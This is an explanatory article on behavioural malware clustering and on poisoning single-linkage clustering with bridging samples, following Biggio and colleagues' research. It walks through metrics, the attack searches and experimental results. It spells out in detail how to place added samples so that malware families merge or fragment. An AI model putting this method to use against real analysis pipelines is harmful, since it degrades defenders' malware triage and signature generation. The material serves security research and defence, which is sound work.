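# Poisoning behavioural malware clustering with bridging samples

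## How malware is grouped into families, and what the groups are for

Behavioural malware clustering groups malicious programs by what they do when they run. Analysts run each file in a sandbox, an isolated and monitored computing environment. Software turns the log of the file's actions into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups files with similar numbers, without anyone labelling them first. Poisoning is an attack in which someone adds files to the collection to change how the algorithm groups the rest. A bridging sample is a file designed to sit between two groups so that the algorithm joins them.

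Analysts want the groups to match malware families. Joyce, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *ClarAVy*, define a family as a collection of malicious files that come from the same source code, but work on behaviour often extends the term to programs that do the same things. Investigators use the family to understand an intrusion, attribute it and clean up after it. But a full manual analysis of one sample can take hours or days, so people can analyse only a small fraction of new samples this way. Karbab and Debbabi (2025), in *Applying Graph Analysis for Unsupervised Fast Malware Fingerprinting*, use 250,000 new samples a day as their reference figure.

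Grouping malware by behaviour has an advantage over grouping it by file contents, because behaviour is harder to disguise. Malware authors compress, encrypt and rewrite their files, so two copies of one program can look quite different on disk. However, running a file takes far more computing time than reading it. A single run also shows only one path through the program, so a file that waits for a command from its operator may do nothing of interest during that run.

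### From a sandbox run to a distance

*Automatic Analysis of Malware Behavior using Machine Learning* (Rieck, Trinius and colleagues, 2011) describes the method behind Malheur, an open-source clustering tool. The paper's data include Allaple, a worm whose file contents change from copy to copy. A single copy of Allaple can illustrate the method's steps.

The sandbox, CWSandbox, runs the file and intercepts its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to do things such as open a file or send data. CWSandbox overwrites the start of each system-call function with a jump to its own code, which logs the call and its arguments, then lets the call go ahead. The resulting log is the behaviour report. For Allaple, it includes the creation of a file named urdvxc.exe and a large number of ping scans. In one week of files from an antivirus vendor, reports ranged from 15 to 103,039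 entries, with an average of 11,921.

Malheur then rewrites the report in a compact code. Each system call becomes a short numeric instruction. For example, "move file" becomes 03 05, where 03 stands for the file system and 05 for the operation. The call's arguments follow, from most to least stable, so directory names and file extensions come before changeable details such as individual file names. An analyst can set the tool to read only the call (level 1) or to include the more stable arguments (level 2). Because both levels leave out the changeable arguments, a worm that picks random file names still produces the same instructions each time.

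The next step turns the sequence into a feature vector. Each run of q consecutive instructions in the report, for a fixed q, is a q-gram. The vector has one position for each possible q-gram, set to 1 if the q-gram occurs anywhere in the report and 0 if it does not. Rieck and colleagues give a toy example with only two instructions, here called a and b. The report "a b a b" contains the pairs ab and ba but neither aa nor bb, so its vector is (0, 1, 1, 0), with positions in the order aa, ab, ba, bb. Repeating a pair does not change the vector. Real vectors are far longer. At level 2 with q = 2, a set of 1,000 reports easily yields more than 100,000 distinct q-grams, and nearly all of them are absent from any one report.

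Long reports contain more distinct q-grams than short ones, which would distort comparisons, so Malheur divides each vector by its length to give it length 1. The distance between two reports is then the ordinary straight-line distance between their vectors. If one report has m distinct q-grams, the other has n, and they share s, the definition works out to

d² = 2 − 2s / √(mn).

Two reports with identical sets of q-grams have a distance of 0, and two with no q-grams in common have the maximum distance, √2, or about 1.41. The report "a b b b" contains the pairs ab and bb. It shares only ab with "a b a b", so d² = 2 − 2/2 = 1 and the distance is 1.

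As a side effect, the division gives each q-gram more weight in a report that has few of them. Adding two new q-grams to a report that had two moves its vector by about 0.77, while adding two to a report that had a hundred moves it by about 0.14.

### From distances to clusters

Hierarchical clustering starts with every sample in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, producing a tree. The analyst divides the tree into groups by choosing a cut-off distance above which clusters are not merged. A linkage rule defines the distance between two clusters, based on pairs of points with one point from each cluster. Single linkage uses the distance between the closest pair, complete linkage uses the distance between the farthest pair, and average linkage uses the mean distance over all pairs.

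Four points on a line show how the choice of linkage can change the clusters. A is at 0, B at 1.0, C at 2.1 and D at 3.3, and the cut-off distance is 1.5. Single linkage merges A and B first, at distance 1.0, then adds C, which is 1.1 from B, and D, which is 1.2 from C. All four end up in one cluster, although A and D are 3.3 apart. Complete linkage also merges A and B first, but it measures C's distance from that pair to the farther member, A. That distance is 2.1, so C merges with D instead. The farthest members of the two pairs are 3.3 apart, which exceeds the cut-off, so the algorithm stops with {A, B} and {C, D}. Average linkage produces the same two pairs, with a mean distance of 2.2 between them.

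*Single-link and complete-link clustering*, a textbook section from the Stanford NLP Group, calls what single linkage did in this example chaining. Each merge depends only on where two clusters are closest, so a string of points can extend a cluster a long way regardless of its overall shape. Complete linkage favours compact clusters, but a single outlier can increase the farthest-pair distance so much that the algorithm splits a group most people would leave whole.

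Malware researchers have used both rules. Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014) report in *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* that Bailey and colleagues, the first to cluster malware by its actions on the host computer, used single linkage, and that Perdisci and colleagues used it to cluster malware by its web traffic. Rieck and colleagues chose complete linkage, but their tool, Malheur, also offers single linkage, which is the setting Biggio and colleagues attacked.

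Comparing every pair of reports takes much more computation as the collection grows. Rieck and colleagues reduced the work with prototypes, which are real reports that each represent a group of near-identical ones. Their procedure picks one report as the first prototype, then repeatedly adds the report farthest from the existing prototypes until every report is within a set distance of one. Complete linkage then clusters only the prototypes, and each remaining report joins the cluster of its nearest prototype.

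K-means, another clustering algorithm, requires the analyst to choose the number of clusters, k, in advance. It starts with k centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until the centres stop moving. The result can depend on where the centres start. With k = 2 and the four points above, starting centres at A and D produce the clusters {A, B} and {C, D}, while starting centres at B and D produce {A, B, C} and {D}.

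DBSCAN finds dense regions using two settings, a radius and the minimum number of neighbours a point must have within that radius to count as a core point. Core points within the radius of each other belong to the same cluster, along with any non-core points within the radius of a core point. All other points are noise and belong to no cluster. With a radius of 1.15 and a minimum of two neighbours, B is a core point because A and C are both within the radius. A and C have one neighbour each, so they join the cluster as non-core points, and D, 1.2 away from C, is noise. With a radius of 1.5, C also becomes a core point, which brings D into the cluster. scikit-learn's *Clustering*, the user guide of a common machine-learning library, warns that too small a radius leaves most of the data as noise, while too large a radius merges neighbouring clusters, eventually into one. It also describes single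 linkage as "not robust to noisy data".

### Precision, recall and F-measure

Researchers judge a clustering by comparing it with family labels from another source, usually antivirus products. Malware studies calculate precision by counting the samples in each cluster that belong to its most common family, adding up these counts and dividing by the total number of samples. Precision is high when most samples in each cluster come from the same family. For recall, they count how many samples of each family are in the cluster that contains the most of them, then add up these counts and divide by the same total. A clustering that keeps most of each family in one cluster therefore has high recall. The F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R).

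Suppose there are ten samples, six from family X and four from family Y.

| Clustering | Precision | Recall | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four X; two X; four Y | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| Four X; two X with four Y | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| All ten together | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Ten clusters of one | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.33 |

The clustering in the third row has lost all information about the families but still scores 0.75, because there are only two families and one of them is large. When all the reports merge into a single cluster, the F-measure depends on the largest family's share of the data, so a fall in the score means different things on different datasets. Rieck and colleagues tested Malheur on 3,133 reports from 24 classes, none with more than 300 reports. By the same formulas, a single cluster would score only about 0.17 on that data.

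On those reports Malheur reached 0.95 at level 1 and 0.936 at level 2, and the score hardly changed for cut-off distances between about 0.6 and 1.1. An earlier method by Bayer and colleagues, which finds approximate groups by hashing similar reports to the same value, reached 0.881, but on runs made six weeks later, so the recorded behaviour was not quite the same. These scores are good, but they come from data that were somewhat easy to cluster. The researchers kept only files on which most of six antivirus products agreed and dropped classes with fewer than 20 samples, and files on which the scanners disagree are probably harder to cluster too.

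### What the clusters are for

The most direct use of these groups is triage, deciding which samples an analyst reads. Rieck and colleagues ran *Malheur* on the 33,698 reports mentioned above, from files that the vendor Sunbelt Software had collected in the first week of August 2009. They processed the reports one day at a time. *Malheur* first assigned reports that lay close enough to a known prototype to clusters from earlier days, then clustered the remainder. Over the week, 22,472 reports matched an existing cluster, 7,617 went into new ones, and 3,609 were held in reserve because their groups had fewer than ten members. This produced 434 clusters with 1,805 prototypes in total. An analyst who reads only the prototypes reads about one report in nineteen and trusts the clustering for the rest. The current version of *Malheur* can also work as a filter, assigning new reports to known groups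 before anyone inspects them by hand.

The clustering algorithm doesn't name its clusters, so the researchers next gave each of the ten largest a family name, using the label that Kaspersky's scanner assigned most often to its members. They waited eight weeks to do this, to give Kaspersky time to update its signatures for files that had been new in August. The Allaple copy ended up in a cluster made up entirely of Allaple.

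Other clusters matched the labels less closely. Files labelled Basun appeared in three of the ten clusters. All of them contacted the same host, but afterwards some failed to communicate, some fetched Windows updates and some connected to malicious websites. The files shared code but behaved differently, and a score based on the labels would count the split as an error. Another large cluster had no malware label. It held harmless self-extracting archives from tools such as WinZip and WinRAR, grouped together because they behave alike.

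Family names are also unreliable. Joyce and colleagues note that Andromeda, Gamarue and Wauchos are three vendors' names for one family, and that related antivirus products tend to repeat each other's verdicts, so apparent agreement among scanners may reflect only one independent verdict. Clustering helps by pooling evidence from many files, but if the majority label is wrong, every file in the cluster receives it.

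Signature generation is the use of clusters that most directly affects ordinary computers. A signature is a pattern that detects further samples of a family. Clusters make signatures easier to find, because any pattern that all members of a cluster share and other programs lack is a candidate. Sunbelt used the same August files to create and update the signatures in its VIPRE antivirus product. Perdisci and colleagues built their clustering of web traffic to generate network signatures automatically. A signature generator of this kind assumes that the cluster's membership is correct.

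### Methods in current use

*Malware Clustering in the Wild* (Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that researchers use k-means more than any other clustering algorithm, chiefly because it can handle large collections. Density-based and hierarchical methods have become more common since about 2020. One project used HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN that searches over all radii instead of one, to group more than 600,000 ransomware samples and derive signatures for whole families. In a study of malware for connected devices, however, the related density-based algorithm OPTICS left up to 68% of the samples outside any cluster. The survey concludes that no method is best everywhere, and that the choice and scaling of features often matter as much as the algorithm.

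Benchmark results also favour k-means, with qualifications. In *Clustering Malware at Scale*, Mocko, Ševcech and Chudá (2025) ran about 300 clusterings on two public datasets, Bodmas (134,435 files) and Ember (800,000), and on a private industry collection with 9.6 million files for training. All three contain harmless programs as well as malware. They compared k-means, DBSCAN, hierarchical clustering and BIRCH, which first compresses the data into many small subclusters and then groups those. K-means and BIRCH performed best on average, and k-means had the best single result on every dataset.

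Their main measure was homogeneity, which reaches 100% when every cluster contains only one label. K-means scored 92.5% on Bodmas, 82.77% on Ember and 77.64% on the private set. However, it used 2,000 clusters on Bodmas and 50,000 on each of the others, many times the number of known families, and homogeneity tends to rise with the number of clusters whatever the algorithm. The V-measure, which also penalises scattering a family over many clusters, was between 10% and 16%. Analysts who mainly want pure groups may accept such low scores. The comparison also disadvantaged hierarchical clustering, which ran out of memory at high cluster counts, so the researchers trained it on a subset and used a classifier to assign the rest.

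The benchmark provides little evidence about behavioural clustering, because nearly all its features come from reading files rather than running them, and Mocko and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about dynamic features. Much recent work also avoids running the files, for speed. Karbab and Debbabi, for instance, compare the machine instructions inside each file, link similar files into a network and look for densely connected communities in it. They processed 250,000 samples, which they estimate is about a day's worth, in 12 minutes, but placed only 48% of them in a group. According to the survey, researchers still cluster on network traffic and other runtime signals, more often with hierarchical schemes or Gaussian mixtures, which model the data as overlapping bell-shaped clouds.

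S and colleagues barely discuss deliberate interference in their survey. In one short paragraph in a list of open problems, they include "cluster-poisoning strategies" among the things that might break families into misleading groups, and elsewhere they say that the behaviour of AI-driven clustering under adversarial conditions is under-explored. They report no experiments on the subject and do not cite the work of Biggio and colleagues, which was then twelve years old. Yet anyone can submit files to the public analysis services VirusTotal and Anubis. Biggio and colleagues point out that registered users can collect malware from these services, which they then cluster.

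## How one added sample can join two families

The idea of corrupting a clustering with planted records came from research on surveillance. In a 2007 master's thesis at Queen's University in Canada, *Counter-Surveillance in an Algorithmic World*, Dutrisac split surveillance into collecting information, analysing it and acting on the result. Earlier counter-surveillance had mostly interfered with collection and action, but Dutrisac attacked the analysis, with techniques for subverting classification, association rules and cluster analysis.

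*Hiding clusters in adversarial settings* (Dutrisac and Skillicorn, 2008) describes how a group that is trying to hide appears in data. The group is doing something illicit, but its members try to look normal, so its records are only slightly unusual and form a small cluster on the edge of a large normal one. Many mainstream algorithms cannot detect these fringe clusters, and Dutrisac and Skillicorn also subverted more sophisticated algorithms by adding a few carefully chosen records. Later researchers credit them with the bridging attack.

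Skillicorn (2009), in *Adversarial Knowledge Discovery*, argues that analysts have to keep adapting as both normal behaviour and their adversaries change. The abstract in Skillicorn's *Recent Publications* explains that an analyst who simply picks the best-fitting model gives adversaries predictable ways to hide and to manipulate the result. Skillicorn's undated guide, *Tips for Adversarial Analytics*, notes that k-means and density-based methods tend to absorb a fringe group into the larger group beside it. Hierarchical clustering may expose the group as a branch that joins the tree late. Single linkage is a hierarchical method, so a method can be fairly good at exposing fringe clusters and still be easy to bridge.

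### The attacker model

A bridge changes how the algorithm groups other people's records, whereas a fringe cluster only hides the attacker's own. *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Ariu and colleagues, 2013) builds this difference into a general model of attacks on clustering, which specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

An attacker may aim to violate integrity, availability or privacy. An integrity violation changes the grouping of particular samples and leaves the rest of the clustering mostly intact. An availability violation makes the whole result as bad as possible, which amounts to a denial of service against the people who rely on it. A privacy violation extracts information about a system's users from the clustered data. In work on spam filters and other classifiers, an integrity violation means getting a malicious item past the filter.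 Clustering has no predefined malicious or legitimate class, so Biggio and colleagues define the violation by how the grouping changes.

A poisoning attack is an availability violation. The added samples need do nothing except worsen the clustering, although in practice they may also have to pass as malware. An obfuscation attack is an integrity violation, in which the attacker alters samples that still have a job to do. The model therefore limits how far each one may move from its original position. In the simplest strategy, the attacker moves a sample a straight towards d, the nearest sample in the chosen cluster, and stops at the maximum permitted distance:

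a′ = a + α(d − a), where α = min(1, d_max / ‖d − a‖).

The attacker's knowledge has four parts: the data, the features, the algorithm (including the rule for cutting the tree) and its settings. Someone who lacks the data may be able to collect a substitute from the same source, for example by running honeypots, which are machines left vulnerable on purpose so that malware will infect them. In the general form of the problem, the attacker chooses a set of samples A′ to maximise

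E[g(A′; θ)].

Here θ is one possible combination of dataset, algorithm and settings, and g measures how well the samples serve the attacker's goal. The expectation E averages g over the combinations the attacker considers possible. An attacker with perfect knowledge has only one combination to consider, so the expectation equals the value of g for that combination.

Biggio and colleagues assume in all their calculations that the attacker has perfect knowledge. Few real attackers would, but the assumption gives a rough estimate of the most damage a less informed attacker could do. The estimate is not a strict upper limit, because the search method can miss the best attack.

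The attacker can add up to m samples but cannot change or delete anyone else's. In the 2013 version, the added samples must also stay within a fixed range of feature values, such as the smallest box that contains all the data.

### Measuring the damage

Suppose four samples lie on a line, with A at 0, B at 1, C at 3 and D at 4, and the cut-off distance is 1.5. Single linkage produces the clusters {A, B} and {C, D}, because the gap between B and C is 2. An attacker adds a fifth sample at 2. It is 1 away from both B and C, so the algorithm now puts all five samples in one cluster.

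To put a number on this change, Biggio and colleagues compare the clustering of the original samples with and without the added one. They write a clustering as a matrix Y, with a row for each sample and a column for each cluster, and a 1 wherever the sample belongs to the cluster. Before the attack, the rows for A and B are (1, 0) and the rows for C and D are (0, 1). Multiplying Y by its transpose gives YYᵀ, which has a 1 wherever two samples share a cluster:

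| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The multiplication also removes the arbitrary numbering of the clusters, because swapping the columns of Y leaves YYᵀ unchanged. YYᵀ has the same size for any two clusterings of the same samples, even if one has three clusters and the other has thirty.

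After the attack, every entry in the corresponding table, Y′Y′ᵀ, is 1. The attacker's objective is to maximise the distance

d_c = ‖YYᵀ − Y′Y′ᵀ‖_F.

The subscript F stands for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each entry of the difference is 0, 1 or −1, so the sum of squares is the number of entries that changed. In the example, 8 entries changed, so d_c is √8, or about 2.83. The table lists each pair of samples twice, for example as (A, C) and (C, A), so the squared norm counts a pair twice when whether they share a cluster changes. The 8 entries therefore come from four pairs, AC, AD, BC and BD.

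| Clusters after the attack | Different pairs changed | Squared norm | d_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B}, {C, D} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {A}, {B}, {C}, {D} | 2 | 4 | 2.00 |
| {A, B, C}, {D} | 3 | 6 | 2.45 |
| {A, B, C, D} | 4 | 8 | 2.83 |

Biggio and colleagues describe d_c as the number of changed pairs, which understates the damage on large datasets. A value of 250 means that 62,500 ordered pairs changed, or 31,250 if each pair is counted once.

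Merging two intact clusters with a and b samples changes ab pairs. Joining two clusters of 100 changes 400 times as many pairs as joining two clusters of five, so the objective favours attacks on large clusters. An attacker can use the objective without family labels, but because it ignores them, a high score doesn't guarantee harm. If the algorithm had wrongly split one family into two clusters, a bridge between them would raise d_c and improve the clustering.

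The score also depends on where the analyst cuts the tree after the attack. Biggio and colleagues assume the cut that brings the result closest to the clean clustering. No analyst could choose it without knowing the clean clustering, but assuming the best possible cut gives a minimum figure for the damage. In the example, adding the fifth sample leaves all neighbouring samples exactly 1 apart. A cut-off of 1 or more puts all five in one cluster, and a lower cut-off leaves each on its own. Isolating every sample gives the lower d_c, 2.00 against 2.83, so the assumed cut-off is below 1. A sample designed to join two clusters can therefore break both apart, which is mostly what happened in the first simulations.

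### Searching for the best bridge

No formula predicts how a hierarchical clustering will change when someone adds samples. An attacker could treat the algorithm as a black box and try many small changes at random, but would have to run it an enormous number of times. Biggio and colleagues instead use a greedy search, adding one sample at a time and considering only a few positions for each.

The positions follow from how single linkage works. The Stanford NLP Group's textbook describes its clusters as connected components. If every two points within the cut-off distance are linked, then any points connected by a path of links belong to the same cluster. The textbook also relates single linkage to the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the points. Removing the links in this tree that are longer than the cut-off distance leaves the clusters.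 Getting k clusters means removing k − 1 links, which mark the narrowest gaps, where the clusters would have merged next.

The search then repeats four steps:

1. Cluster the current data and list the k − 1 links that the cut removed.
2. Take the midpoint of each link as a candidate.
3. Choose the candidate with the highest score.
4. Add it to the data, and stop once m samples are in.

The three versions of the attack differ only in how they score the candidates. In Bridge (Best), the attacker adds each candidate in turn, runs the clustering again and calculates the actual d_c. In Bridge (Hard), the attacker skips these trial runs and assumes that each candidate will merge the two clusters on either side of it. The attacker then changes Y′ to match the assumed merger and uses it to estimate d_c.

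Bridge (Soft) also assumes a merger, but it replaces the zeros and ones in Y′ with probabilities. To estimate the probability that a sample x belongs to a cluster c, the attacker averages exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖² / h) over the cluster's members xⱼ, multiplies the average by the cluster's share of all samples, and rescales the results so that the probabilities for x add up to 1. For the original four points, with h set to their average distance of 2.33, B belongs to its own cluster with a probability of 0.89. A is farther from the gap and belongs to its own cluster with a probability of 0.99.

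The value of h controls how much the clusters blur into each other. With the formula as printed, a very small h gives back the zeros and ones, and a very large h gives every sample the same probabilities. Biggio and colleagues state these two limits the other way round, but they set h to the average distance between samples to avoid both.

Best and Hard can choose different bridges, as a small example shows. Clusters P and Q have ten samples each and R has fifty. The gap between P and Q is 1.5, the gap between Q and R is 2.5, and the cut-off distance stays at 1. A sample added midway between P and Q is 0.75 from each, so it joins them and changes 100 pairs, while one added midway between Q and R is 1.25 from each and joins nothing. With Best, the attacker learns this from the trial runs and bridges P and Q. With Hard, the attacker expects the midpoint between Q and R to change 500 pairs,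 so they choose it and get no immediate effect.

That sample could still become part of a chain. Two more samples, one halfway along each remaining part of the gap, would connect Q to R. But connecting a stray poisoning sample to Q changes no pair of original samples, so that step does not improve the score under Best or Hard. Soft is meant to reduce this problem. Its scores vary more smoothly, so the attacker may start a bridge between two large, distant clusters even if they join only several samples later.

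Best requires by far the most computation. With 40 clusters, the attacker needs 39 trial runs to choose the first sample. If each added sample reduces the number of clusters by one, merging everything takes 39 + 38 + … + 1 = 780 trial runs. Hard and Soft need no trial runs, only one clustering per round to supply the new links. Rerunning the clustering for each candidate was still the main obstacle to larger attacks in 2026, according to *Sonic* by Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues. Their attack alters existing samples instead of adding new ones, and saves time with a substitute algorithm that can update a clustering without starting again.

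A sample placed at random usually leaves the grouping of the original samples unchanged. If it has no neighbour within the cut-off distance, it becomes a singleton, a cluster of one. If it falls inside an existing cluster, it just joins that cluster. It can merge two clusters only if it lands within the cut-off distance of both. On a crowded two-dimensional plot this can easily happen by chance, but with dozens or hundreds of features the suitable region is a tiny part of the space.

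Singletons are harmless only if the analyst lets the number of clusters grow. If the analyst fixes the number at 40, each distant outlier takes up one cluster, and the algorithm merges real clusters to keep the total at 40.

### Bridges between binary vectors

In *Malheur*'s feature space, usually no behaviour report can produce the exact midpoint between two samples. After scaling, all the nonzero entries in a report's vector are equal, but averaging two vectors would give the features they share twice the weight of the others.

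Biggio and colleagues therefore built the bridging samples differently in their 2014 attack on *Malheur*. They copy the smaller of the two samples and add features that only the other one has, until the copy is as close to equidistant from both as possible. They never remove features, because that might break the program, and analysts might then leave it out of the clustering. They also skip any candidate whose feature vector is already in the data.

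When the two samples have the same number of features, this procedure ends at their union, which has every feature found in either sample. For vectors with m and n features, *Malheur*'s distance is √(2 − 2c), where the cosine c is the number of shared features divided by √(mn).

Suppose two samples, X and Y, have 10 features each and share 8. Their cosine is 0.8 and they are 0.63 apart. Biggio and colleagues found an average cut-off distance of 0.49 for the *Malheur* data, so this link alone would not join X and Y. An added sample that combines their features has 12, including all 10 of X's. Its cosine with X is 10/√120, or 0.91, so it is 0.42 from X, and it is the same distance from Y. Both distances are below 0.49, so the added sample joins X and Y, along with whatever clusters they belong to.

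If X and Y share only 5 features, they are 1.0 apart and their union has 15 features. The union is 0.61 from each of them, too far to connect to either, and it becomes a singleton. A chain of three samples does work:

| Link in the chain | Features at each end | Shared | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to first sample | 10 and 12 | 10 | 0.42 |
| First sample to union | 12 and 15 | 12 | 0.46 |
| Union to third sample | 15 and 12 | 12 | 0.46 |
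| Third sample to Y | 12 and 10 | 10 | 0.42 |

The first sample is X plus two of the features that only Y has, and the third is Y plus two that only X has. Leaving out the union of X and Y breaks the chain, because the two 12-feature samples share only 9 features and are 0.71 apart. Adding three features to X instead of two doesn't help, because the resulting sample is already 0.496 from X.

By the same arithmetic, a union can join two samples of equal size at a cut-off distance of 0.49 only if they share at least 71% of their features, which means they are no more than about 0.76 apart. A midpoint on a straight line could bridge a gap of 0.98, so the binary format makes bridging harder. A larger cut-off distance makes it easier. Biggio and colleagues found an average cut-off of 0.63 on a newer set of malware, and at that setting the single union point, 0.61 from both X and Y, would have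 joined them.

Adding features at random works poorly under these rules. If an attacker copies a 10-feature sample and adds two random features, the copy is 0.42 from the original and normally joins the original's cluster. With ten random features, the distance is 0.77, and the copy ends up alone unless those features happen to match another sample.

The attacker may also not know the cut-off distance. Biggio and colleagues suggest guessing low, which requires more samples. Evenly spaced samples on a straight line can bridge a gap of length L at cut-off t if there are at least L/t − 1 of them. If the gap is 3 and the cut-off is 1, two samples are enough, but an attacker who assumes a cut-off of 0.5 to be safe would use five.

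### Why single linkage is exposed

Single linkage defines the distance between two clusters as the shortest distance between their members, so a bridging sample needs only one close neighbour in each. It can join two clusters of a thousand samples as easily as two clusters of two, if the gap is the same. With average linkage, adding one sample to a cluster of 100 reduces its mean distance to another cluster by at most about 1%.

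Complete linkage also resists this kind of merger, but one added sample can still do some damage. In the four-point example, suppose the attacker places the extra sample at 2.1 instead of 2. Complete linkage first pairs it with C, 0.9 away. D is then 1.9 from the farther member of that pair, beyond the cut-off distance of 1.5, so D ends up alone. The attacker has separated C from D without joining either to A and B, which changes one pair instead of the four a merger would change.

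In ordinary data, chaining occurs when stray points happen to form a bridge between groups. NVIDIA's software guide *Single-linkage* advises against single-linkage clustering when such bridges should not merge groups. An attacker, however, can calculate where to put a bridging point. For this reason, Biggio and colleagues say that research on the stability of clustering under random noise doesn't carry over directly to deliberate attacks.

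They expected methods based on averages or density to resist poisoning better, though not necessarily obfuscation, and warned against applying their results to other algorithms without further tests. Villani and colleagues point out that HDBSCAN*, a newer method, behaves much like single linkage when its minimum number of points is set to 1. DBSCAN clusters are harder to bridge when the algorithm requires more neighbours, because the added samples must then be packed densely enough to count as core points. Even so, Crussell and Kegelmeyer describe joining two DBSCAN clusters with a series of added points in *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit*.

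## First simulations on traffic features and handwritten digits

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues tried the three bridging attacks on artificial points, malware traffic and images of handwritten digits. The attacker had perfect knowledge and added one sample at a time, and the researchers reclustered the data with single linkage after each addition. For comparison, they ran two attacks that did not use bridges. In Random, the attacker adds a point anywhere in the smallest box that contains the data. In Random (Best), the attacker draws k − 1 such points, where k is the current number of clusters, tries each one and adds the one that changes the clustering most. They ran every experiment five times on freshly drawn samples.

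The artificial data were 80 two-dimensional points in a standard banana-shaped pattern, divided into four clusters. The attacker could add up to 20 points, or 20% of the resulting data.

The malware experiment used a simplified version of Perdisci and colleagues' system for clustering malware by its web traffic. Six numbers described each sample:

- the number of GET requests, which ask a web server for a page
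- the number of POST requests, which send data to it
- the average length of the web addresses
- the average number of parameters in a request
- the average amount of data in a POST request
- the average length of the server's responses

Biggio and colleagues rescaled each number to lie between 0 and 1. Each run used 475 of 1,000 samples from March 2010, and the attacker could add 25 more, or 5% of the total. To choose the starting clusters, they cut the tree where the Davies-Bouldin index was lowest. The index compares how spread out the clusters are with how far apart they are, and needs no family labels. This cut gave about nine clusters per run.

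The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images, so each feature vector has 784 numbers. Biggio and colleagues used only 0s, 1s and 6s, and kept the 700 images of each digit closest to that digit's average, so that the data began as three clean clusters. Each run used 330 images per digit, 990 in all, and the attacker could add ten more, or 1%.

### Split and Merge scores

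Two scores, both calculated without the poisoning samples, measure how the clusters changed. Split is the average number of final clusters that a starting cluster ends up in. Merge is the average number of starting clusters that contribute to a final cluster. Suppose clusters P and Q turn into X, Y and Z, where X holds part of P, Y holds the rest of P and part of Q, and Z holds the rest of Q. P and Q each end up in two final clusters, so Split is 2. X and Z each draw on one starting cluster and Y draws on two, so Merge is (1 + 2 + 1)/3, or 1.33. If both scores are 1.00, the attack did not change how the original samples were clustered.

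The formulas in the 2013 paper use a maximum where this definition uses an average, but the published scores cannot be maxima. A maximum would be a whole number in each run, and the average of five whole numbers cannot be 1.02. A later paper by the same group defines both scores as averages.

| Attack | Artificial points, 20% (Split / Merge) | Malware, 5% (Split / Merge) | Digits, 1% (Split / Merge) |
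|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.15 / 1.29 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Random (Best) | 1.40 / 1.54 | 1.00 / 1.34 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Bridge (Best) | 2.40 / 1.40 | 1.49 / 1.31 | 33.9 / 1.02 |
| Bridge (Soft) | 3.85 / 1.22 | 2.76 / 1.12 | 33.9 / 1.02 |
| Bridge (Hard) | 3.75 / 1.21 | 2.41 / 1.10 | 34.0 / 1.02 |

Both scores count the same overlaps between starting and final clusters, so the number of starting clusters times Split equals the number of final clusters times Merge. On the artificial points, Bridge (Soft) therefore turned four clusters into about 13. On the malware it turned nine into about 22. (In discussing the malware results the paper mentions three starting clusters, but only nine is consistent with the 20 to 25 final clusters it reports.)

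Random points had no effect on the malware clusters because each one formed a new cluster. Random (Best) merged some clusters, and its Merge score of 1.34 was the highest of the five attacks. With only six features, an attacker who can test several random positions will sometimes find one that joins two clusters. The bridging attacks still changed more pairs of samples. Bridge (Soft) took the lead as the share of poisoning samples approached 5%, which Biggio and colleagues attribute to the bridges it starts between distant clusters. However, its lead over Bridge (Hard) in Split is smaller than the standard deviations across runs (0.84 and 0.73).

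The attack had its largest effect on the digits, where adding two images, 0.2% of the data, raised the number of clusters from three to 100, the most the experiment allowed. At most two of the 100 clusters can have contained more than one digit, because three starting clusters with a Split of 34 make 102 overlaps. The first images the attacker added looked like blends of a 0 and a 6 or of a 1 and a 6. By the tenth image, the attacker was placing bridges between fragments of the 0s, with no further gain.

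Adding random images had no effect on the clustering of the digits. Biggio and colleagues conclude that a large number of features protects a clustering against random points but makes it far more vulnerable to well-placed ones. The protection follows from how rarely a random point lands near two clusters at once. The added vulnerability is less certain, because the digits differed from the malware in much more than the number of features. They had fewer and larger clusters, and the researchers had selected typical images.

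### Why bridges break clusters apart

In these experiments, the bridging samples mainly split clusters, although each is meant to join two. This happened because of how the researchers cut the tree after each attack.

In a simple example, two clusters lie on a line, each a row of samples spaced 1 apart, with a gap of 1.5 between the rows. Any cut-off distance from 1 up to just under 1.5 separates them correctly. Adding a sample in the middle of the gap, 0.75 from each row, makes any cut-off of 1 or more merge the rows. A cut-off below 1 prevents a complete merge but also breaks the links within each row, so no cut-off recovers the original clusters.

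If the samples within each row were only 0.2 apart, the analyst could lower the cut-off to 0.5 and recover both clusters, leaving the added sample on its own. Lowering the cut-off fails to recover both clusters only when half the gap between them is no longer than the longest link holding one of them together. A single bridge is therefore not a lasting threat to compact, well-separated clusters, although a longer chain of added samples can still join them.

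When no cut-off restores the clean clusters, an analyst has to accept either a merger or some fragmentation. Biggio and colleagues assumed the cut that changed the fewest pairs, which for large clusters usually means fragmentation. Merging two digits with 330 images each would change 330 × 330 = 108,900 pairs. Suppose instead that a lower cut leaves 33 images of each digit on their own and the other 297 together, which matches a Split of 34. Each digit then loses 10,329 pairs, for a total of 30,987 across all three digits. The fragmented clustering looks worse, with about a hundred clusters instead of two, but it changes less than a third as many pairs.

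This rule favours the defender, and a real system could apply it only if it already had the clean clustering. A real analyst might apply the Davies-Bouldin index again, which would not necessarily select the least damaging cut, or might keep the same cut-off distance as before, in which case every completed bridge would merge two clusters. The low Merge scores are therefore weak evidence of how often bridging samples would merge families in practice, because they mostly reflect a cutting rule that avoids mergers whenever fragmentation does less damage.

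The rule also counts pairs of samples regardless of how the clusters will be used. An analyst might find one merged cluster easier to repair than dozens of fragments, or the other way round.

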